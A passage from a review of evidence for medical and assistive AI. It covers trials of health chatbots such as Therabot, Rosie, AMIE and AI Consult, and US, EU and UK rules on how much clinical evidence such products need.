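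Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that without a control group they can't tell how much would have changed anyway as people's illnesses developed. Ada Health, which employs several of the paper's authors, is less cautious in its announcement, which quotes Cotte as saying that the tool "transforms how they navigate care". CUF independently audited the statistics, but an audit can't make up for the lack of a control group.

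Selection is another problem, because the comparison of plans with appropriate care covers 382 of the about 16,000 people who completed an assessment. To join, patients had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which mainly makes sense for someone who already wants an appointment. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who stayed at home, including any who should have sought care.

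The safety data are reassuring but limited. Of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned, five (2.4%) later needed the emergency department. The return-visit rate was 9.8% among people who went there directly, but they were probably sicker to begin with. CUF's records also miss many hospital admissions, because private hospitals ask for a large deposit and many patients go to public ones instead.

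Bean's study had no patients, and Cotte's had no control group. A trial could include both by giving some of an app's users the symptom check and the booking buttons, giving others only the buttons, and following both groups through their medical records.

### Apple's study of 200,000 users

A much larger study with real users began on 15 November 2026. Apple plans to recruit 200,000 people in the United States and give them an app that answers health questions, according to Landi (2026) in *HLTH26*. OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool doctors already use, supplies the underlying medical information. According to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), the researchers hope to evaluate users' trust, how well they understand the answers, how helpful they find them, and whether the app helps them deal with their doctors.

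Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026) reports that the study will run for more than a year, with ratings of individual answers and monthly surveys. That is long enough for people to form habits. The study's focus on understanding also directly addresses the second loss in Bean's experiment, but someone can understand and trust a wrong answer. If the app led one user in 10,000 to delay urgent treatment, about 20 participants would be affected, and a survey might miss them all because people don't always know that a delay harmed them. Apple could look for such cases in medical records if participants agreed.

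*Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that Apple could use the findings to develop products. Ratings and surveys suit that purpose. To show that the app improves people's decisions, Apple would also need a comparison group, such as volunteers who get access a few months later. Participants must be over 21 and own an iPhone 15 or newer, so the results may not apply to people who can't afford a recent phone. Some of them might turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor either.

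## Medical chatbots tried on patients

Bean and colleagues asked people to imagine being ill. Other researchers have given medical AI to people with depression, kidney failure or an urgent doctor's appointment, or to the clinicians treating them, and then measured something about the patients. These studies involved the right people in the right setting, and their weaknesses are mostly in what the researchers compared the AI with and what they measured.

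### A therapy chatbot against a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot. They trained it on material drawn from established practice, including cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful habits of thought and behaviour. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report recruiting 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They were randomly assigned to four weeks with Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104).

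Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, gives the average fall in depression scores:

| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 points | 2.63 points | 3.50 points |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |

People who used Therabot also improved more on anxiety and disordered eating than people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

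The last column is the best estimate of what Therabot added. Dartmouth's own figures look more impressive because they describe only Therabot's users. *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. After eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved slightly more than half as much. If the 51% refers to the eight-week scores and both groups started at the same level, Therabot's advantage over waiting is only about 24 percentage points.

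A waiting-list control group accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean, which are likely here because people tend to answer an advertisement about depression when they feel particularly bad. But this comparison can't show which part of the treatment worked. Therabot's users also got daily prompts and a place to put their worries into words, and, as in the BOCCO emo trial, everyone knew which group they were in. Waiting may even slow people's recovery if they put off looking for help elsewhere because they expect treatment soon. Therabot's advantage might therefore be smaller against an alternative such as a daily writing exercise.

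For many people, though, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is waiting. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A health service can use the waiting-list result more or less directly if it has nothing else to offer, but not if it is choosing between a chatbot and a cheaper self-help course.

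### A chatbot for new mothers against a book club

Rosie, a chatbot from the University of Maryland, answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, a paper on an early pilot, describes how the chatbot draws its answers from a knowledge base. When Rosie detects a possible emergency, it sends hotline numbers, and a social worker contacts the user within 24 hours. According to Maryland Today's *$3.7M NIH Grant Supports Development of Chatbot to Help New Moms, Babies*, Rosie is also meant to notice signs of postpartum depression and refer users for help. Depression is therefore a fair outcome to measure, even though Rosie doesn't provide therapy.

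Norell and colleagues tested the chatbot Rosie for a year with 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or caring for a baby under six months old. They randomly assigned half to Rosie and half to a monthly children's book club. Gallagher reports that Rosie made no detectable difference to either main outcome. Depression scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, were 0.23 points lower with Rosie (95% confidence interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher). Anxiety scores on the GAD-7, which runs from 0 to 21, were 0.10 points higher (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). The groups also didn't differ significantly in emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, use of effective contraception or sleep.

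The two trials differ in almost every way that could matter:

| | Therabot | Rosie |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot does | Therapy | Answers health questions |
| Symptoms at the start | Clinically significant | Mostly mild or absent |
| Comparison group | Waiting list | Monthly children's books and optional contact with staff |
| Follow-up | 8 weeks | 12 months |
| Reported use | 6 hours on average | 98.4% asked at least one question |

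Participants' initial symptoms probably explain much of the difference from the Therabot trial. The median PHQ-9 score in the Rosie trial was 3 at the start, so at least half of the participants could not have improved as much as Therabot's users did. For most of them, the trial tested whether a chatbot could keep fairly healthy people well through a demanding year. It didn't settle that question either. Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common with Rosie as with the book club, but the confidence interval of 0.70 to 2.36 is compatible with anything from a 30% reduction to more than twice as many cases.

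The other likely explanation is the product itself. Rosie may answer a mother's question about her baby's rash well without making her less depressed. But Therabot had a different purpose and its users were more severely affected, so comparing the two trials can't separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by recruiting mothers who already have postpartum depression and randomly assigning them to a therapy chatbot or to Rosie.

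Low use is harder to judge. The Brighter Side's *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care* quotes Jacobson as saying that people spent an average of six hours with Therabot, about as long as eight therapy sessions. Asking Rosie one question takes much less time. The researchers also paid Rosie's users 50 cents per question, up to $45, so some may have asked questions mainly for the money. Among those users, the more engaged had anxiety scores 1.63 points higher. Anxious parents probably ask more questions, so this doesn't mean that Rosie made them anxious, but it doesn't suggest that heavier use would have helped either.

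The longer follow-up is the least convincing explanation. If Rosie had helped at first and the benefit had then faded, earlier measurements should have shown it, but the analyses over time agreed with the 12-month result. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* reports a pilot of a Spanish version that lasted only three months. It also found no significant difference between the chatbot and a book club, though it was too small to rule one out.

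Anxiety and stress fell significantly among Rosie's users in that pilot. The researchers suggest that the book club may also have helped people, through the books themselves, time spent reading with a child and a feeling of support. Norell and colleagues likewise think their book club may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

A chatbot can show an advantage even when the comparison group also receives treatment. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy. Like Therabot's users, these students had symptoms. The investigators still considered the chatbot best suited to early intervention or use alongside other care, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help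 Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

In one unfavourable result from the main Rosie trial, among participants who were pregnant when they joined, those with the chatbot reported 1.40 times as many pregnancy complications as those without it (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.92). Chance is a plausible explanation, because testing nine independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold gives a 37% chance of at least one significant result even if the treatment affects none of them. Rosie may also have taught people to recognise symptoms they would otherwise have ignored, in which case more reported complications could be a sign that it was working. All the outcomes were self-reported, so the trial can't distinguish more complications from better awareness of them, though medical records might.

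### AMIE, with a doctor watching every chat

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses. After it did well with actors playing patients, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with real patients at a large primary-care practice in Boston. *The Lancet* published their study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, in October 2026.

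Up to five days before an urgent appointment, each patient chatted with AMIE by typing on a computer. AMIE asked about the problem, summarised what it had gathered so that the patient could correct it, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A supervising doctor watched the whole chat through screen sharing and spoke to the patient afterwards to clear up any mistakes. The doctor who would see the patient received the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks later, three other doctors established the final diagnosis from the patient's records, without seeing AMIE's suggestions.

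One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them also went to their appointment. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, which they were told to do if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the conversation, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

Brodeur and colleagues describe three chats in which the supervisor stepped in. In one, AMIE had mistaken a past operation for a future one. In another, the supervisor asked more about the symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in the third, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published study, reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. Someone using such a chatbot alone at home would not get these additions, and a missing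 instruction about when to go to hospital could matter a great deal.

The supervisors were therefore part of what the study tested. The same is true of Therabot. According to Brodeur and colleagues, staff monitored all of its responses and contacted patients if a response was inappropriate or raised immediate safety concerns. Therabot's developers warn that generative AI can become dangerous to people in a mental health crisis if no clinician oversees it.

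The AMIE study also left out many of the hardest cases. Patients couldn't take part if clinic staff had judged that they needed emergency care, if they were known to be pregnant or if their complaint concerned mental health. They also had to have a laptop or desktop computer and speak English as their main language. Two people still started a chat about a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, because the clinic's records gave a different reason for their visit. Such chats would be much more common with a chatbot open to the public. Because no participant needed emergency care, the study couldn't test whether AMIE would tell someone to seek it. A hundred chats are also too few to rule out uncommon harms.

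AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the patient's final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). Its first suggestion was right in 55 (56%). These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy somewhat, because in 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. It rested instead on the judgement of a doctor who may already have read AMIE's list.

Other doctors, who didn't know which suggestions came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses and treatment plans as similar in quality to those of the patients' own doctors, although the human plans were more practical and cost-effective. This is a reasonable check on AMIE's reasoning, but the patients' doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. The study also doesn't show what difference AMIE made to the patients, because it had no group who went to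 their appointments without it.

Brodeur and colleagues measured little about the patients beyond their opinions. Most rated the conversation favourably, and their attitudes to AI improved after the chat. However, fewer than half thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Patients' ratings tended to be lower than those from the actors in earlier AMIE studies, who had no real medical secrets to worry about. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect a basic limit of simulated consultations.

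The appointment doctors were also mostly positive. They read AMIE's output and completed a survey for 44 visits, and found it helpful for preparing in 33 of them. For another 16 visits, they hadn't had a chance to read the output.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of its authors work for Google. The study shows that a closely supervised chatbot can fit into a busy clinic, which is sensible to establish first. To find out whether patients get the right treatment sooner or recover faster, researchers would have to assign some of them to ordinary appointments.

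### AI Consult: fewer errors, no clear change for patients

AI Consult advises clinicians instead of patients. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, developed it with the supplier of its medical records software, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most users are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As they fill in a patient's record, the tool checks it for mistakes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they decide how to respond to it.

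In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The researchers also had language models rate the notes. Errors were less common with AI Consult, by the amounts shown in the table.

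| Type of error | Rated by doctors | Rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% |

The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, according to the doctors' ratings. This is much stronger evidence than an exam score because the clinicians were treating real patients and could ignore the advice.

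GPT-4.1's ratings showed a larger effect than the doctors' ratings for three of the four types of error. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start working towards it. AI Consult is itself a language model that evaluates clinicians' notes, so its users may learn to write notes that other language models rate highly. If Penda had relied on GPT-4.1 alone, it would have reported an improvement in treatment about 70% larger than the one the doctors saw.

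The doctors' ratings have a similar weakness, because they were also based on notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement in history-taking could therefore come from clinicians writing down questions they had always asked. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, though this would mostly add noise rather than favour either group.

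When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.23), and about 60% of patients had no outcome data. The measure was also insensitive, because about 96% of those who answered were recovering with or without AI Consult. An 80% chance of detecting a real half-point difference would require answers from roughly 24,000 patients per group, and Korom and colleagues had fewer than 8,000. The result is compatible with a small benefit or none.

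Another outcome, whether patients sought care elsewhere after the visit, might have misled Penda. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines, in the raters' opinion, were less likely to do so (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. A clinic that measured quality by how many patients stayed could end up rewarding needless prescriptions.

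In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% less common with the tool, a difference that could easily have been chance, and clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached its users and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The 12.7% reduction comes from the weeks that followed. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might see much less improvement. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, which could mean longer queues in a busy clinic.

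Two deaths during the rollout show that good advice from the tool does not ensure a good outcome. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have AI Consult. The tool was running silently for research and had produced several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs. In the group whose clinicians did have the tool, an infant with a fever, vomiting and low oxygen died during the first month. AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alert. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

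OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Korom and colleagues call for larger studies designed to detect effects on patients. Those studies would also benefit from measuring an outcome that fewer patients reach without help, such as recovery from a serious infection.

### Dialysis patients and the need for information

Hwang and Lee (2026) ran a pilot trial with 45 people on dialysis at three South Korean hospitals. Dialysis filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. These patients have to manage their medicines and diet between sessions, and often have questions that nobody has time to answer. The trial measured their need for information, an outcome that falls between a rating of the AI and a change in health.

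Hwang and Lee first had 15 clinical experts rate four language models' answers to 60 questions from patients. They used the highest-rated model, GPT-4o, to build two chatbots that looked up information in the same knowledge base before answering. One also used the patient's clinical data. They then randomly assigned patients to the personalised chatbot, the general one or standard care for four weeks, and 14 people in each group completed the trial. Patients rated how much they needed information about medication, diet and diagnosis on five-point scales.

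This outcome is closer to a real benefit than the experts' ratings are. An expert can confirm that an answer about potassium is accurate, but only the patient knows whether it helped them decide what to cook. The outcome still doesn't measure health, because a patient might feel well informed about potassium and eat too much of it, or feel sure of a limit that is wrong. Blood tests and hospital admissions could reveal such problems.

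For an alignment claim, however, information is valuable in itself. If patients say they want to understand their diet, a chatbot that helps them do so has met one of their needs, even if their blood tests don't change. Diet was the most common subject, accounting for 29% of the 691 questions patients asked.

The personalised chatbot did better than the general one, leaving its users with an average remaining need of 2.93 for both medication and diet information, compared with 3.86 for users of the general chatbot. The estimates also favoured the personalised chatbot over standard care, but these differences were smaller and not significant. People with the general chatbot therefore seem to have ended up needing slightly more information than people with no chatbot. With 14 people per group, that could easily be chance, but a trial of the two chatbots alone would not have revealed the possibility.

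Hwang and Lee estimate that a trial would need 50 to 55 people per group to confirm an advantage over standard care. It might also matter how long the participants have been on dialysis. Nine of the ten patients who had been on it for one to three years engaged with Hwang and Lee's chatbot, compared with five of the 18 who had been on it for at least four. Long-term patients may already know most of what a chatbot can tell them.

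## What regulators and reporting standards require

Whether a company has to test a product on people before selling it depends largely on what the company says the product is for. US law calls this the intended use, and EU law calls it the intended purpose. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device in both the US and the EU, but one sold as a way to relax usually isn't, even if it runs on the same language model and attracts the same people who are unhappy.

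### The FDA's routes for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect how the body works. Makers can sell many low-risk devices without a review. Most other devices take one of three routes:

- For 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. This doesn't require a new study with people.
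- The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. They have no predicate, so the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective.
- Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and usually requires clinical studies.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices. Of these, 668 (97%) went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) warn that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates, the earlier devices with which new ones are compared. Suppose the FDA cleared a scan reader in 2015 based on stored images. One company could get its 2020 product cleared by comparing it with that reader, and another could get its 2026 product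 cleared by comparing it with the 2020 one, without anyone measuring whether patients did better.

### Wellness products and general chatbots

Some health products fall outside these routes. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document from January, describes low-risk products, meant only for general wellness, that the agency doesn't intend to examine as devices. Their makers may claim, for example, that they help people relax, manage stress or improve their general mobility. Makers can also mention some chronic conditions in cautious terms, for example by saying that tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". Claiming that a product treats an anxiety disorder, or that a computer game treats autism, takes the product out of this category.

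Careful wording isn't always enough for a product to qualify under the policy, which excludes products that could endanger people without specific controls and those that offer treatment guidance or prompt specific clinical action. But if a product qualifies, its maker generally needs no clinical evidence. The FDA warns that a product's inclusion does not establish that it is safe or effective.

General-purpose chatbots are currently outside the FDA's jurisdiction, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. It has also started a pilot, TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

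In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper raises the idea of combining benchmarks with clinical confirmation before a device reaches patients, according to the agency's announcement (FDA, 2026). It also raises the idea of controlling patient-facing tools more tightly, because patients may lack the expertise to recognise errors (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

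The web page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set expectations for evidence. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### The EU Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021. It covers products whose makers intend them to diagnose, monitor or treat disease, or to compensate for a disability. Software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device.

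Every medical device needs a clinical evaluation, in which the maker gathers and assesses evidence that the device is safe and works as intended. The maker can use published studies of an equivalent device, or rely on technical tests alone if it can justify why clinical data would not be appropriate. It must run a new clinical investigation only for implants and for devices in class III, the highest risk class, with some exceptions.

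Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is class I. An independent organisation called a notified body checks devices in class IIa and above, while makers of most class I devices certify their own products.

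The regulation also requires makers to reduce errors in use by considering users' knowledge, surroundings and physical condition, including disabilities. Makers would struggle to do this well without testing the device with those users, but the regulation doesn't set a number of participants or a length for the tests. According to *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, the regulation also doesn't specify how to conduct studies of AI devices.

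In 2025, Prof Valmed became the first language-model product approved as a class IIb device, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. It searches medical guidelines and literature to support clinical decisions.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that a notified body has to check, and systems for uses listed in Annex III to the Act, such as triaging emergency patients or recognising emotions from faces and voices. Providers of high-risk systems must:

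- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and consider whether it could harm children or other vulnerable groups
- use data that represent the people and settings the system is meant for
- test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance
- keep records, explain the system's limits and make human oversight possible
- meet EU accessibility requirements.

The duty on data could make a difference, because a company that trained a high-risk fall detector only on young volunteers falling onto mats would struggle to argue that its data represented 80-year-olds. The duty on testing is weaker, because the provider chooses the measures. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* points out that the Act does not yet specify trials that measure outcomes, so a provider might satisfy the testing duty with a benchmark.

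None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The law firm Cobalt confirms that the second group includes medical devices.

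A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. For a companion robot like ElliQ, which gets a software update every few weeks, it would be hard to decide which update counts as a significant change.

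The duties may also be reduced for some products. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product-safety laws give equivalent protection, so providers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. The European Union has moved machinery, which could include some guide robots, to a separate regime. The Commission must add comparable AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

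### Three products and six claims

The table shows how a maker could describe the same function in two ways.

| Product | Claim that usually needs no clinical evidence | Claim that can make it a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Walking app | Gives directions to pedestrians | Helps blind people avoid obstacles |
| Companion robot | Keeps people company and helps them relax | Treats depression |
| Health chatbot | Provides general health information | Assesses symptoms and advises whether to call an ambulance |

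Even if the walking app counted as a medical device, it could be sold in the United States without a clinical trial. US regulations define an "electronic vision aid" as a device that turns images of objects into sounds or touch signals for people with impaired vision, which seems to fit an app like Mobilio. The FDA puts such aids in its lowest risk class and exempts them from 510(k) review.

In the EU, an app that helps blind people avoid obstacles appears to count as a medical device because it compensates for a disability, so its maker would need a clinical evaluation. But the app doesn't inform a diagnosis or treatment, so it would probably be class I. The maker could then certify it without a notified body, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices would not apply. An app that could send someone into traffic might therefore get less outside scrutiny than software that helps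 a doctor choose a drug. Classification depends on a product's details, and a regulator could disagree with this reading.

What the maker claims matters more for the companion robot. If the maker promises company and relaxation, the robot is probably a wellness product in the United States and not a medical device in the EU. If the maker promises to treat depression, both the United States and the EU require evidence for that claim, though not necessarily a randomised trial. A robot that recognises emotions from the user's face or voice could also be high-risk under the AI Act, whatever health claims its maker makes.

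The rules for robots in schools can be looser when the robot has a medical purpose. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from faces or voices in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that infers autistic pupils' emotions might therefore be legal as therapy but not as a teaching aid. This gives its maker a reason to present autism as a condition to treat, which many autistic adults oppose.

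A chatbot's intended purpose may be to give general information, but people will still ask it whether a sudden headache is an emergency, as Bean's participants did. If a company sold that model to patients as a symptom checker, the product would probably need FDA authorisation in the United States. In the EU, it would be at least class IIa, and possibly class III, because bad advice about an emergency can be fatal.

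### How much evidence authorised devices have

Even products that regulators have authorised often lack published evidence. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022. They counted a device as clinically validated if researchers had tested its safety and effectiveness on real patient data. Their results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2024, and MedTech Dive reported these figures:

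| Published clinical validation | Devices | Share of 521 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 226 | 43% |
| Retrospective, such as a test on older records | 144 | 28% |
| Prospective, without randomisation | 126 | 24% |
| Randomised trial | 22 | 4% |

The figures add up to 518, which leaves three devices unexplained. A company without a publication may still have run tests and kept the results private.

The prospective category includes some very modest studies. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that a doctor could try an AI-assisted ultrasound probe on a patient and rate its usefulness from 1 to 5, and the team would count this as prospective. Such a test can reveal a confusing interface but not whether the patient benefited.

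Abulibdeh and colleagues searched a larger group, the 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025, for evidence of benefits to patients. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. Only three of these trials had a patient-centred main outcome, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Another 28 measured a substitute for such outcomes, such as diagnostic accuracy, and three measured processes such as workflow efficiency.

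The 2024 audit accepted a much wider range of studies, so the 2.5% doesn't show that evidence has become scarcer since then. The figure may also be too low, because the researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries and could have missed trials that companies registered but didn't mention there.

Abulibdeh and colleagues found that almost all the trials excluded children, and that many excluded people with mental impairments or people who didn't speak English. Even for devices labelled for children, the makers of only 18.7% explicitly described validation on data that included children, according to *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*.

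These figures are only indirect evidence about assistive AI, because 78% of the 1,357 devices are for radiology. The FDA's list of AI devices is also incomplete, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. A walking app or companion robot that never goes through FDA review would not appear in these audits.

### Are untested devices recalled more often?

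If clinical testing catches faults, devices without it should be recalled (corrected or withdrawn by the company) more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices with FDA recall records. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance.

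A newer analysis makes the link look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, including 43 that companies had recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

The recall rate was three times as high for devices without a study as for those with one, but the devices also differed in other ways. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. After adjusting for this and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% risk with one. Both estimates were very uncertain. The statistical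 method also pulls weak effects towards zero, so it may understate the real difference.

Recalls measure safety only indirectly. People have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device, while a bad device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, which could partly reflect how widely their products are used.

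The reasons for recalls may be more useful to designers of assistive AI. Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems, such as people not using the software as the manufacturer expected, for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than for any other kind of problem. Benchmarks can't detect usage problems.

### Rules for reporting a study

Some standards for medical AI apply only after researchers have decided to run a study. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a checklist for reporting early, usually small studies of AI decision support in actual patient care. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. These include who used the system, how it fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, any errors or harm, changes to the system during the study, and how patients were involved in the research.

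CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items for trials of AI to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials in medical journals. Researchers should state which version of the AI they tested, what skills its users needed, how people used its output in their decisions, and how they handled poor-quality input. The last of these details would be especially useful in a trial of a photo-description app, because readers could then tell whether the results included unreadable photos.

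Neither checklist requires anyone to run a trial, include disabled people or measure a particular outcome. A careful report on six blindfolded students could follow DECIDE-AI as far as it applies and still be poor evidence about blind people. Journals can make authors complete a checklist, but that doesn't affect companies that publish nothing. Researchers who do publish often leave things out. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, describes such standards as voluntary and reports average compliance of 63% with one of them, a checklist for AI in medical imaging.

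The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments and technologies are worth using. Its evidence standards framework, extended to AI in 2022, sorts digital products by function and sets higher standards of evidence where the risk is higher. A product that helps diagnose or treat people should have a good-quality study showing that it improves relevant outcomes compared with current care. An app that only provides health information needs less evidence.

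NICE also asks companies to show that the intended users find the product acceptable, that its benefits appear in practice, and that vulnerable users have safeguards. This comes closer to covering the five questions than either checklist does. But the framework is a guide for companies and the health service's buyers, not a condition for selling a product, so a company that sells a robot directly to families can ignore it. Separate UK medical device regulations govern sales, and these also depend on the maker's intended purpose.

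### The duty to consult disabled people

Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve persons with disabilities" when they make laws and policies to implement the convention, and in other decisions on issues that concern disabled people. They must do so through disabled people's representative organisations, and include disabled children. In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the convention explained that these should be organisations led by disabled people themselves, not charities that others run for them.

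The Article 4(3) duty binds the parties to the convention, which are states and the EU. The United States signed in 2009 but has not ratified the convention, so the duty doesn't apply to New York's programme of free companion robots. The duty doesn't directly bind companies anywhere, so Mobilio's developers were not required to survey blind and low-vision people before building the app, although they did.

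The article can still affect which products people get. If an education ministry in a member state planned to put social robots in schools for autistic pupils, it would have to consult organisations of autistic people, including children. Those organisations could question the robots' purpose, which most developers in Rizvi's review had apparently never asked autistic people about. They could not veto the plan, and their approval would not show that the robots worked.

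## Which evidence should be required

A company can lawfully sell many assistive products with little evidence, so the law doesn't settle how much evidence it ought to have. Researchers haven't settled it either. An editorial in the journal *Nature Medicine* in 2026, quoted by Tangermann in *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*, complained of "no clear agreement on what level of evidence should be required" to make claims of clinical impact credible. Four answers have serious defenders:

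- Automatic tests are enough to release a system and to keep improving it.
- Intended users must test a system before its release.
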